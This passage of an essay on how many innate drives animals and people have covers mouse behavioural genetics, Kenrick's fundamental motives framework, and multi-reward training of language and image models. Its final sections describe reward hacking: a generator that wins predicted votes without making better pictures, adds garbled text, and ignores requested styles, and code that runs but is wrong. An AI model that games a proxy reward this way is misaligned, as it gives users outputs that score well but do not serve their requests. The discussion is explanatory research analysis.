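The study was also too small to reliably detect weak effects. Bendesky and colleagues calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting a region only if it explained at least 4% of the variation within one sex. A region that appears to affect only nests, or only fathers, may therefore have weaker effects on other behaviours or in the other sex.

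### Running or freezing

Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, showed mice a dark disc that grew rapidly overhead, like a diving hawk. Deer mice tended to run and oldfield mice to freeze. Freezing makes sense in an open field, where a moving mouse is easy to see. A third species that shares much of the deer mouse's range also ran, so freezing probably evolved in the oldfield mouse's lineage. The table gives the number of mice that ran.

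| Threat | Deer mice | Oldfield mice |
|---|---|---|
| Faint disc (32% contrast), five times | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| Darker disc (72%), five times | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| Black disc (100%), five times | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |
| Black disc once, with a hut to hide in | 21 of 28 | 6 of 26 |
| Black disc once, no hut | 17 of 23 | 1 of 20 |
| Rising ultrasound | 12 of 24 | 1 of 19 |

Both species freeze at weak threats and run from strong ones, but oldfield mice need about twice the contrast before they run. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* also describes a similar set of defensive behaviours in the two species and in house mice. Evolution seems to have moved the point at which the mice switch between two old behaviours, freezing and running.

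Baier and colleagues looked for the cause in the brain. Eyesight was unlikely to explain the difference, since the species also responded differently to sound. The superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes, responded much the same in both. The difference appeared one step further on, in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that starts escapes in house mice. Its activity rose and fell with running speed in deer mice but hardly at all in oldfield mice. When they switched on neurons there with light, deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice to slow down. When they quieted the area in deer mice with a drug, the animals still ran from the disc, but as late as oldfield mice do.

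These experiments locate the difference well but show little about how it is inherited. The mice were born in the laboratory, which suggests that the difference is genetic. But Baier and colleagues compared the two species without mapping genes in hybrids, so the genes that changed the threshold might also affect feeding or parenting.

### From separate behaviours to separate rewards

The burrow and parenting studies support part of the evolvability argument, that selection can change one trait more easily when different genes control different traits. They don't show how common such separation is. The crosses reveal only the genetic changes that survived in one lineage or the other, and selection would have removed many mutations with harmful side effects. The genomic regions they identified could therefore be specific to one behaviour even if most new mutations that affect behaviour are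 not.

These studies also separated behaviours more finely than the argument about drives requires. An entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel both keep a mouse safe, and building nests and licking pups both help the pups survive. Better evidence that drives evolve separately would be a genetic region that changes hunger but not fear. Bendesky and colleagues came nearest to this when they tested their 769 hybrids for anxiety on a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones. Their genetic analysis indicated that vasopressin's effect on nest building does not simply come from a change in anxiety.

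None of the studies measured reward. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, a mutation that made prey more fearful changed a reward weight, because the designers had represented fear that way. A real mutation could make a mouse flee sooner or build a poorer nest by changing a movement, a threshold or a hormone, without changing what the mouse finds good or bad. The hindkick is the clearest example of a behaviour that could change this way. The escape threshold is a less clear example, because a mouse that freezes may be just as frightened as one that runs.

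Bendesky and colleagues' study comes closest to showing a separately tuned steering signal. The vasopressin region affects one behaviour, nest building, through a signalling molecule in a part of the brain that handles motivation, and it had no detectable effect on the nests the same mice built before mating. That looks more like a change in what a parent wants than in how well it handles cotton, but vasopressin could equally suppress the act of building. The region that made fathers huddle, lick and retrieve more may be a better candidate, though Bendesky and colleagues did not trace it to a gene. If contact with pups became more rewarding, a father should do more of everything that brings him close to them. A change in one reward might therefore appear in a mapping study as one region with several effects, which is easy to mistake for evidence that drives are not tuned separately.

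Testing whether a reward has changed requires seeing what the animal will learn to do for it. One could breed deer mice with the oldfield version of the nest-building region, as Harringmeyer and colleagues did for burrows, and teach first-time parents to press a lever for cotton, which has little in common with building a nest. If the region makes cotton or nests more rewarding, its carriers should learn faster than their siblings without it and press more times for each piece, but work no harder for food. If it only affects how mice build, carriers should press about as much as their siblings.

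A similar test would work for fear. Mice would smell something unfamiliar just before the disc appears, and on a later day choose between a place with that smell and one without it. If oldfield mice avoid the smell as strongly as deer mice do, the disc is as unpleasant to them and only their response differs. If they avoid it less, the steering signal has probably changed. Running both tests on several hundred hybrids would show whether the regions of the genome that alter what mice learn from a threat differ from those that alter how hard they work for cotton.

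## Human motives sorted by evolutionary problem: the fundamental motives framework

Psychologists who study human motives have mostly started from the problems our ancestors had to solve to leave descendants, such as finding a mate or avoiding infection, because they can't cross two human species to see which drives the offspring inherit separately. They argue that people inherited a separate motive for each problem. The best-known result is the fundamental motives framework, in which the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues list seven motives.

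### Why success means different things

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) imagine an ancestral hunter-gatherer who has no inborn preferences and learns everything by trial and error. To learn from an error, he has to recognise it as one. Suppose he somehow works out that sex leads to children. He must still learn to avoid sex with his sister, because inbreeding greatly reduces fitness. If he then avoids her altogether, he makes another mistake, because helping her spreads copies of his own genes. Sex with an attractive stranger may be worthwhile, but giving help that the stranger never returns usually isn't. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a mind needs as many specialised mechanisms as there are kinds of problem with incompatible definitions of success.

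These errors all reduce fitness, so a hunter-gatherer who could sense his own fitness would need only one definition of success. Like Robson's argument, this one therefore depends on people being unable to learn in one lifetime how their acts affect fitness.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, add the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about how things are do not by themselves establish how they ought to be. We can sense what is there, but not whether it is worth having. To its mother a baby is something to care for, to a leopard it is food, and to a louse it is a place to live. The same man is one woman's husband and another's father. A brain therefore has to start with some values, and it can acquire more by learning what leads to the things it already values.

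This argument is convincing, but it shows only that at least one value must be innate. A rat born caring only about births would satisfy it, and so would a general-purpose learner that inherits only its rewards, like the one in the boxes experiment. Tooby and colleagues accept that the dispute is over how many values are innate, and they propose a way to measure this. For any two kinds of choice, they ask whether a brain could derive the standards for both from the same starting values. People walk to reach other things they want, so they need no separate desire to walk. They do need some sense of effort, because the same person will walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. Food and friendship need separate standards, because the qualities that make food worth choosing, such as flavour, are different from those that make someone a good friend, such as kindness.

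Tooby and colleagues' list from this test includes food, sexual attraction, incest avoidance, parenting, friendship, coalitions, disease, snakes, spiders, habitats and being watched, and they think there are scores more.

Tooby and colleagues also explain how the case of the sister might work. The brain estimates how closely two people are related from cues that used to be reliable, such as seeing one's mother nurse a baby, or growing up in the same household for years. The closer the estimated relationship, the more willing a person is to help and the less interested in sex. The best estimate may differ between these two motives. If a woman mistakes her brother for an unrelated man, sex with him could do great harm, whereas rejecting an unrelated man by mistake usually does little. With help, treating too many people as brothers wastes effort and resources. They suggest that women may therefore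 treat the same man as a closer relative when it comes to sex than when it comes to help.

One reward function with separate terms for sex and for helping could do all this, without separate value functions. Tooby and colleagues also think the brain needs a common currency. A parent whose child is in a python's coils has to weigh fear of the snake against love of the child. Ranking the outcomes would not be enough, because knowing that one outcome is better than another doesn't tell you whether to prefer a 50% chance of the better one to the certainty of the other.

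Another of Cosmides and Tooby's examples is evidence for several controllers but leaves open how many rewards they serve. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each predator, because a single call would not tell the listeners what to do. But in all three cases the monkeys could be acting on the same desire for safety.

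### Rebuilding Maslow's pyramid

In the mid-twentieth century, most behaviourists thought that people were born with a few drives, such as hunger and thirst, and learned the rest. On this view, a baby comes to love its mother because she brings milk. The psychologist Harry Harlow tested the idea on young rhesus monkeys raised in isolation. He gave them a wire "mother" that fed them and a soft one that did not. They came to prefer contact with the soft one, so their desire for it cannot have come from being fed by it.

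Harlow's student Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that people have five independent kinds of need: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). Textbooks usually draw them as a pyramid, with physiological needs at the bottom and self-actualisation at the top.

In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) rebuilt Maslow's pyramid around evolutionary problems. From bottom to top, their levels are immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, mate acquisition, mate retention and parenting. Maslow had put sex with hunger and thirst, and had grouped romantic love, friendship and family affection together. Kenrick and colleagues separate these three bonds because they follow different rules. For example, parents expect to give their children far more than they get back, but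 the same imbalance could end a friendship.

The order of the motives follows *life-history theory*, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited energy between growth, survival and reproduction. People have to grow up before they can find a mate, and find a mate before they can raise children. Kenrick and colleagues draw the levels as overlapping triangles because new parents still get hungry and still care what their friends think. Maslow, by contrast, thought that higher needs largely took over once people had satisfied the lower ones. A motive's place in the pyramid also doesn't determine whether it takes priority at a given moment. Someone having lunch with the boss will forget about food and promotion if a scorpion crawls up their leg, but probably not if an ant does.

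The most controversial change was the removal of self-actualisation. Kenrick and colleagues argue that creative achievement brings status and mates, so it needs no motive of its own. Peterson and Park called this premature in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010). In reply, Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues argued in *Pyramid Power* (2010) that a need belongs in the pyramid only if it had a clear link to reproductive fitness for a substantial part of human evolution and there is a strong case that it matters to all human beings. They think self-actualisation meets neither condition, because it is too vague to connect with fitness and may appeal mainly to people in individualistic Western societies.

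In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues describe a study that asked 565 people what they would be doing if they were realising their full potential, and then how much each motive was reflected in their answers. Status was the motive reflected most. This agrees with Kenrick and colleagues, but the study measured how people think about self-actualisation, which may differ from what drives them to paint or compose.

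Schaller and colleagues exclude the need for meaning for a different reason. They say making sense of the world serves all the other needs and so has no distinct effect on fitness. By that reasoning they should also drop status, which brings allies, resources and mates. Curiosity is a more serious omission. In the boxes and corridors experiments, learners did much better with a reward for opening boxes or doing something new, even though neither counted as fitness. Kenrick and colleagues allow that people may have a general urge to master problems, which would appear early in life and be distinct from status, but they give it no level in the pyramid.

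### Seven motives and their triggers

The later review *Fundamental Motives Illuminate a Broad Range of Individual and Cultural Variations* also lists seven motives: self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, status, mate acquisition, mate retention and kin care. Compared with the 2010 list, it leaves out physiological needs, separates disease avoidance from self-protection, and replaces parenting with kin care.

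Kenrick and colleagues think that particular cues switch each motive on. The table lists some of the cues they proposed in 2010. The disease cues come from their entry on self-protection, and the kin care cues come from their entry on parenting.

| Motive | What is at stake | Cues thought to switch it on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Violence from other people | Angry or unfamiliar men, darkness, unfamiliar places |
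| Disease avoidance | Infection | Unfamiliar smells, people who look physically abnormal |
| Affiliation | Support and shared resources, or being cheated | Familiar faces and returned favours, or broken group rules |
| Status | Respect, allies and resources | Shows of respect or dominance from others |
| Mate acquisition | Desirable partners, or rivals for them | Other people's attractiveness, age and flirting |
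| Mate retention | A lasting partnership, or its loss | A partner's expressions of love, or flirting with someone else |
| Kin care | The survival and success of children | Children's smiles and signs of distress |

Kenrick and colleagues use "motive" to include a way of recognising a threat or opportunity, an internal state such as fear, rules for weighing the options, and a set of responses such as running, freezing or fighting. A motive in this sense is closer to a whole controller than to a single term in a reward function. They compare motives to "subselves", each a collection of small programs for one general kind of problem.

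### Experiments that activate a motive

The main alternative to a list of motives is a simpler scheme in which people approach good things and avoid bad ones. Kenrick, Neuberg and colleagues object in *Goal-Driven Cognition and Functional Behavior* that an insult and a scorpion are both unpleasant but provoke quite different reactions. People avoid a scorpion on a rock, but a parent will rush towards one on a sleeping daughter's leg. If motives are separate, arousing one should have specific effects that a general good or bad mood would not have.

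Schaller, Park and Faulkner tested this in 2003 by asking Canadians, in a dark or a lit room, to rate Canadians and Iraqis on several traits. People startle more at loud noises in the dark, which suggests that they feel more vulnerable. Those in the dark room favoured their compatriots more strongly on traits related to danger, such as being hostile or trustworthy. The dark made no such difference on traits like ignorance, which are just as unflattering but unrelated to danger. A bad mood should have affected both kinds of rating.

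In other experiments, frightened people tended to see anger in the expressionless faces of people from other ethnic groups, but not fear, which they might have seen if they were simply reading their own feelings into the faces. Men with an aroused mating motive saw sexual interest in the neutral faces of attractive women, but women did not make the same mistake about men. Arousing self-protection made both sexes conform more to a group, while arousing the mating motive made women conform more and men less. Kenrick and colleagues explain this sex difference by saying that men look for agreeable partners and women for partners who stand out.

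Most of these effects would be unsurprising even if people had learned the goals involved. Someone searching for lost keys notices small shiny objects, for example, without having inherited a motive to find keys. The experiments show that current goals direct attention and judgment in specific ways, which counts against reducing all motivation to approach and avoidance, but they don't show which goals are innate.

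There are also doubts about whether some of the effects are real. Several studies had found that thinking about romance or looking at attractive women makes men spend more on things that impress others. According to Kenrick and colleagues, men in this state would spend more on cars and watches but less on tissues and tile cleaner. Shanks and colleagues (2015), in *Romance, Risk, and Replication*, examined the published studies on spending and risk-taking together and found strong signs that researchers had left failures unpublished or had tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. They then ran eight studies of their own, with more than 1,600 participants in total, and none reproduced the effects.

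Kenrick, Neuberg and two other researchers replied in a 2019 paper that called such replication practices "unwise". Shanks and Vadillo answered that there was still no evidence for the effects. The findings on men's spending and risk-taking deserve little weight until they are reproduced in large studies with plans published in advance. Shanks and colleagues did not test the dark-room result or the effects on how people see faces, but those findings come from the same period of research and would be more convincing after independent replication.

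### What people say matters most

In 2016 Neel, Kenrick and colleagues published the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how strong each motive is in a person. It has 11 scales for the seven motives because it divides affiliation into three parts, and mate retention and kin care into two each. Kin care, for example, has one scale for one's children and another for other family members. The questionnaire doesn't involve arousing motives in the laboratory, so the failed replications don't affect its results.

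Ko and colleagues unexpectedly found that people ranked finding a mate near the bottom of their goals, although evolutionary psychologists have studied sexual attraction more than almost anything else. In one study, 3,214 adults ranked ten goals by importance. They most often ranked keeping a partner or caring for family first, and overwhelmingly ranked finding a partner last. These adults were interested in life coaching and were 47 years old on average, so the researchers checked other groups.

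The same pattern appeared among the 1,560 Americans in Neel and colleagues' original study and among 7,296 people in 27 countries, whose average age was 24. It held in every country. Across the 27 countries, care for family scored 1.54 standard deviations above mate-seeking; by convention, psychologists call a gap of 0.8 large. Men scored higher than women on mate-seeking, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. Even among single people, care for family scored 1.03 standard deviations above mate-seeking.

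The largest survey is *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022). It collected answers from 8,998 people in 32 countries between 2016 and 2019, and from 6,917 people in 29 countries between April and November 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Nineteen countries took part both times, for a total of 42 countries and 15,915 people. The same team analysed the results in *Family still matters* (2022). Concern about disease was substantially higher during the pandemic, as one would expect of a motive that responds to threats, but family motives still ranked above both mate-seeking and disease avoidance.

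The samples were young, averaging 24 and 29 years old, and about three in five participants were women. Different people answered in the two waves, so the survey can't show how any individual changed. Some people may also have exaggerated how much they care about their families. Ko and colleagues reply that single people report a much stronger interest in finding a partner, so the answers seem to reflect people's circumstances. When Ko and colleagues asked what people would do to get the most pleasure out of life, mate-seeking rated as highly as family care, so people don't give family the best score on everything.

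These rankings fit adaptation-executing better than a desire for descendants. People put family first even while birth rates are falling. A motive for looking after relatives doesn't have to include a motive for having more of them, so someone can be devoted to two children without wanting a third.

The survey shows that people in many countries prioritize seven motives similarly, but not that there are exactly seven, because the researchers chose the motives before they wrote the questions. A survey with questions about curiosity or justice might have found that people everywhere care about those too.

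### From five motives to fifteen

Other researchers who started from evolution produced different lists. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes one by Bugental, who identified five main tasks of social life. Aunger and Curtis (2013), in *The Anatomy of Motivation*, compared some twenty earlier lists, found little agreement among them, and proposed 15 motives of their own.

| List | Number | Motives |
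|---|---|---|
| Maslow, 1943 | 5 | Physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, self-actualisation |
| Bugental, 2000 | 5 | Attachment, group membership, mating, exchange between equals, power |
| Kenrick and colleagues, 2010 | 7 | Physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, mate acquisition, mate retention, parenting |
| Later fundamental motives | 7 | Self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, status, mate acquisition, mate retention, kin care |
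| Aunger and Curtis, 2013 | 15 | Lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attraction, love, nurture, creation, hoarding, affiliation, status, justice, curiosity, play |

Some of the disagreement is superficial. Seven of Aunger and Curtis's motives roughly match the later seven. Fear corresponds to self-protection, disgust to disease avoidance, lust to mate acquisition, love to mate retention and nurture to kin care, and affiliation and status appear in both lists. Hunger and comfort are bodily needs, which the later list leaves out on purpose. The real differences are over attraction, creation, hoarding, justice, curiosity and play. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups worked from the same theory and much of the same literature.

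The number of motives also depends on how finely one divides them. Maslow compared needs to a nest of boxes, in which one box contains three others, each of those contains ten, and each of those contains fifty, so one could correctly count 3 needs, 30 or 1,500. Kenrick and colleagues likewise say that people have a great many separate goals but fewer motivational systems. *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About When Meeting Another* measured 11 descriptions of motives and reported seven, choosing the broadest description wherever a motive had more than one. This makes the results easier to read, but it means that the number came from the theory rather than the data.

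### Questionnaires, modules and brains

Researchers often treat a group of questions that people answer alike as a separate motive, but this is a weak basis for claims about the brain. Answers to ten questions about football and ten about opera would fall into two clear groups, though nobody is born with a drive for either. Answers can also go together for reasons unrelated to distinct motives. *COVID-19 symptoms and compliance* used a Chinese version of the inventory with one question for each of 11 motives, and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.745. Alpha measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. With 11 questions, this value implies an average correlation of about 0.2 between any two. People who rated one motive highly therefore tended to rate the others slightly higher too, perhaps because some people prefer high numbers.

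Brain evidence does not always match the framework's divisions between motives. Kenrick and colleagues cite studies in which social rejection engaged some of the same circuits as physical pain, although their list puts rejection under affiliation and injury under self-protection. They also cite evidence that the hormone oxytocin plays a general part in social attachment, which would link the motives concerning partners, children and friends. Motives can share circuits or hormones and still be distinct, but the evidence doesn't show that the brain has seven separate systems.

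Critics also doubt that the mind contains special-purpose modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea influential in 1983, when he described modules with features such as being closed off from most of what a person knows. Status seeking is unlikely to be such a module, because working out who has status in an office takes all kinds of general knowledge. But Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, point out that Fodor considered none of these features strictly necessary and thought of modularity as a matter of degree. Tooby and colleagues use "module" for any evolved specialisation, whether or not it is closed off in this way. They expect specialisations to share many parts but combine them differently. Kenrick and colleagues also expect motives to share some mechanisms.

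This is a fair reply to critics who attack only the idea of sealed modules. It also makes motives harder to count, because two specialisations that share most of their circuits might not look separate in a wiring diagram. A theory that allows any amount of sharing is hard to refute with a brain scan, which gives some support to the common complaint that evolutionary psychology is untestable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* includes untestability and storytelling among the objections it discusses.

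### What would count as a principled number

A list of evolutionary problems isn't enough to work out how many drives there are, because one drive can help solve several problems. A liking for company, for example, can bring food, protection and mates. One problem can also need several drives. Tooby and colleagues think that choosing food alone takes innate responses to salt, sweet, bitter, sour and savoury tastes, to fat and to the smell of rot.

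Their question about starting values would give a better count of motives if researchers tested it on animals and people instead of imagining the answer. A motive would belong on the list if a learner with all the other motives, an ordinary lifespan and ordinary surroundings would not acquire it. Harlow's experiment comes close to this test. He separated the soft mother from the milk that was supposed to explain the monkeys' affection, and the monkeys still grew attached to her. By this standard, courtship would probably not belong on the list, for the reason Samuelson and Swinkels give.

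It is hard to tell whether the desire for status is innate. Respected people get help, resources and partners, so a child who wanted only those things could learn to want respect. If the desire is innate, it should appear in children before respect has brought them anything else. It should also persist in people who never benefit from it, because learned rewards tend to lose their appeal when they don't lead to other rewards. This can't be determined from the surveys, because nearly all their participants were adults who had had years to learn what respect brings.

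The number of innate motives needed would depend on the kind of learner and its environment, since Sorg and colleagues found that the value of an extra reward depends on the learner's limits. A species with a long childhood and a good memory might need fewer than one that has to fend for itself at birth. Another reason Tooby and colleagues treat their count as a minimum is that evolution may have built in things an animal could have learned only slowly or at some risk.

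Researchers would also have to say what they are counting. To count reward terms, they would test which outcomes an animal will learn to work for without having learned to value them. To count value functions, they would change one need and see whether the animal could immediately use what it already knew about satisfying that need. To count controllers, they would look for responses that they could trigger or block separately. The correct counts could differ. For example, a vervet might have one reward term for safety from predators and three controllers for achieving it.

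## Training language models on several rewards at once

Engineers write the rewards they use to train a language model, so they know how many there are, whereas nobody knows how many rewards a person is born with. Engineers can also train the same model again with the rewards combined differently and compare the results.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. Once it has learned to predict ordinary text, engineers train it further by reinforcement. The model answers the same question several times, and a *grader*, which may be a program that runs tests or a second model that judges the text, scores each answer. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers it for those in the worse ones. A rat tastes the sugar it gets as a reward, but the model normally doesn't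 receive its score as input. The score only changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so this training resembles natural selection as much as it resembles a rat's learning.

Graders often check a language model's output for several things. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes database queries, which must run and return the right rows. A model that uses other programs must pick the right program and write its request in the right form. A separate checker can score each requirement, usually as pass or fail.

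Overall quality is much harder to measure. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about five million votes, in which people chose the better of two pictures, to train a model to predict such votes. They then used its predictions as the only reward for an image generator, FLUX.2-dev. The predicted preference kept rising during training, but the real quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. At its best, the generator beat its original version in 50.7% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Rewarding it only for including what the user had asked for gave 36.6%, and using both rewards gave 58.9%. Predicted votes are a proxy for good pictures, as sweetness is for good food. A generator trained on them for long enough makes pictures that score well without being good, as saccharin is sweet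 without being nutritious.

### What adding the scores first throws away

The simplest way to use several rewards is to add them up, which gives one reward function with several terms. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, then compares each total with those of the other answers to the same question:

credit for an answer = (its total − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

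Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is correct but in the wrong format, two are wrong but in the right format, and one is wrong and in the wrong format. The table compares the credit GRPO gives each answer with the credit it would get from normalising each reward separately, by the same formula, and adding the results.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Total | Credit if added first | Correctness, normalised | Format, normalised | Credit if normalised first |
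|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.73 | −1.00 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

If the scores are added before they are normalised, answers A, B and C get the same credit, so training does not favour the correct one. Normalising the scores before adding them gives A more credit than B and C.

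Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identified this problem and named their paper after the remedy, which normalises first. In their own example there are only two answers. If one passes both checks and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them 0.71 and −0.71. It gives exactly the same credit if the better answer passes only one check. Normalising first doubles the credit when the better answer passes both. (Their figures use a slightly different standard deviation from the table's.)

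Normalising first has side effects of its own. Answer A earns more than B because only one answer in four was correct, while two had the right format. Nobody decided that correctness matters more. In general, if a share *p* of the answers pass a check, the gap in credit between passing and failing is

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The gap between the normalised scores of passing and failing answers is 2 when half the answers pass and about 4.1 when one in 16 does. It is also 4.1 when 15 in 16 pass, so a single formatting mistake among 16 answers can count as much as a single correct solution. The method also doesn't help when two rewards conflict completely. If two of three answers pass only the first check and the other passes only the second, each answer's two normalised scores cancel, so their sum is zero, as it is under GRPO. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who mention such a group and expect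 the model to learn something from it because the normalised scores for each reward are not zero.

The method brought modest gains. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, to call other programs. They gave one reward of 0 or 1 for format and another from −3 to 3 for making the right call. Over five runs, average accuracy on a standard test was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO for the model with 1.5 billion weights, and 40.9% and 39.2% for the one with 3 billion. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves some of the differences between totals, but when they tried this, the smaller model never learned the format, perhaps because the correctness score had a range six times as wide.

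### The easy reward comes first

The same group also trained models on 40,000 competition math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is easier than answering correctly, and with either method the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

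Cutting the weight of the length reward to three quarters or a half made little difference to how often a model with 7 billion parameters exceeded the length limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows this model's results on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
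|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When trained on two independent rewards, the model gave much shorter answers. Its accuracy rose by up to four points on four test sets but fell below its starting level on the fifth, AIME. Only GDPO with the conditional reward made the model both briefer and more accurate on AIME. The effect on length is much clearer than the effect on accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference is about one problem, and on two of the other test sets the model was slightly more accurate with GRPO than with plain GDPO.

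In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same model to write computer programs, with and without a reward for code that runs without crashing. On one set of problems, adding this reward to GDPO training cut the share of programs that crashed from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%. On another set, crashes fell from 36% to 28%, and the pass rate fell too, from 48% to 45%. Code has to run to be correct, but a program that runs and gives the wrong answer still earns the added reward.

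### Separate policies for separate rewards

GDPO still ends with one number per answer, and one model learns from it. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, go further. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy, or way of choosing words, for each reward. It adds one more policy that learns to produce bad answers of every kind, so that the model can steer away from them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix tells the network which policy to use. To choose a word, the program combines the scores that the policies give it:

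score = α₁ × (correctness policy's score) + α₂ × (format policy's score) + … − γ × (bad-answer policy's score).

The weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1 + γ. In one test with three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave 0.55 to the policy they favoured and 0.25 to each of the other two, and set γ to 0.05. Favouring the correctness policy gave the most correct answers, and favouring the format policy gave the most answers in the right format, without further training. This resembles the rat with separate values for food and water, who can change her mind as soon as she is thirsty. However, PRISM's policies are not full subagents, because they have no value functions.

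The sum has a weakness like the one that kept the animal waiting at the junction. The combination is exact for whole answers, but the program chooses one word at a time, and the sum for the next word does not reflect whether the policies will agree on later words. Liang and colleagues do train the policies on answers that the combined policies generate. When each policy trained on its own answers instead, accuracy on a test of program calls fell from 53.5% to 52.5%. The drop is small but in the direction that Russell and Zimdars's analysis of subagents would suggest.

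On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the small model DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave answers that were both correct and in the required format 28% of the time after training with PRISM, compared with 9% after training with GDPO. Most of the gain was in format, since accuracy alone was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO. For the largest model tested, with 3 billion weights, PRISM's overall lead over the best rival method was only 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points for a third model, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The component scores they list for GPQA average 47.6, not the 58.5 they give, and the corrected lead is about 2.6 points.

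They also trained models on correctness alone, then on correctness and format, then on correctness, format and length. As they added rewards, correctness hardly changed under PRISM but fell clearly under GDPO. GRPO kept correctness fairly steady but made much less progress on format and length. At least in small models, adding rewards therefore makes a single policy perform worse on some of them, and separate policies reduce this loss. But PRISM has to compute every word once for each reward and once more for the bad answers.

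### Sending each reward to the right words

GRPO and GDPO both give every word in an answer the same credit. If a database query is correct except for one wrong column, that column gets as much credit as the rest of the query. A rat rewarded only for giving birth would have similar trouble working out which meals had helped.

Zhai and colleagues use the separate checkers to solve this credit assignment problem within an answer. Each checker relies on some information, such as the required format, an error message from the database or the correct query. Their method, MRTPO, runs the model over its own finished answer twice. The first time, the prompt includes the information behind all the rewards, and the second time it leaves out the information for one of them. Words whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs are the ones that matter to that reward. Each word's share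 of the credit is then

weight = ½ + ½ × (the word's relevance / the average relevance in the answer).

A word with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the normal credit, and an irrelevant word gets half. These multipliers average 1, so the answer as a whole gets as much credit as before. In one query, the model referred to a table named "phone" as "telefone". The penalties for failing to run and for returning the wrong rows fell mainly on that word and on the columns the model had selected, while the credit for good format went to the tags that separate the parts of the answer.

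A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.2% accuracy on database queries with MRTPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 70.9% with GRPO. To test whether the gain came from how MRTPO distributes credit among words, Zhai and colleagues shuffled the credit weights at random within each answer. Accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. When they calculated relevance for all the rewards together, accuracy was 72.6%, so about a third of the gain over GDPO depended on treating the rewards separately.

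MRTPO also trained models faster. When models learned to call other programs, 97% of its test answers had the right format after ten steps, against 2% for GDPO, although the two methods finished with similar results. The largest final gains came when each prompt contained between five and 13 separate instructions, such as ending with a certain phrase. On IFBench, which tests kinds of instruction not seen in training, two models satisfied every instruction in a prompt 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points more often with MRTPO than with GDPO. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method helps more as the number of rewards grows. That is plausible, but the three tasks differ in many other ways, and one of the two models did worse than with GDPO on another test of instructions. The method also can't assign a reward for length to particular words, because length doesn't depend on any one word.

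Engineers have a reason to keep rewards separate even when needs don't change. A checker that examines one part of an answer helps show where the answer went wrong, and adding its score into a single total loses that information.

### A reward that cancels another

Ban and colleagues ran into a different problem when they added rewards. Although their generator was now training on predicted votes, on including what the user had asked for and on leaving out what the user did not want, it still learned to win predicted votes without making better pictures. In 205 failures they examined, the generator repeatedly put garbled writing into pictures that needed none, and made pictures look like photographs when the user had asked for a cartoon or a storybook illustration.

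Ban and colleagues built a detector for each fault and tried two ways of using the detectors. One added a reward term for passing them. The other was a veto, which removed any positive credit for predicted votes if a detector found a fault but gave no extra reward to pictures without faults. The detectors applied only where the fault would go against the user's wishes, so a realistic picture was fine if the user wanted one. The team ran the experiment with two vote-predicting models, their own and a public one called PickScore. The table shows how often the trained generator beat the original, as judged by another AI model.

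| Use of the detectors | Own vote predictor | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Extra reward term | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
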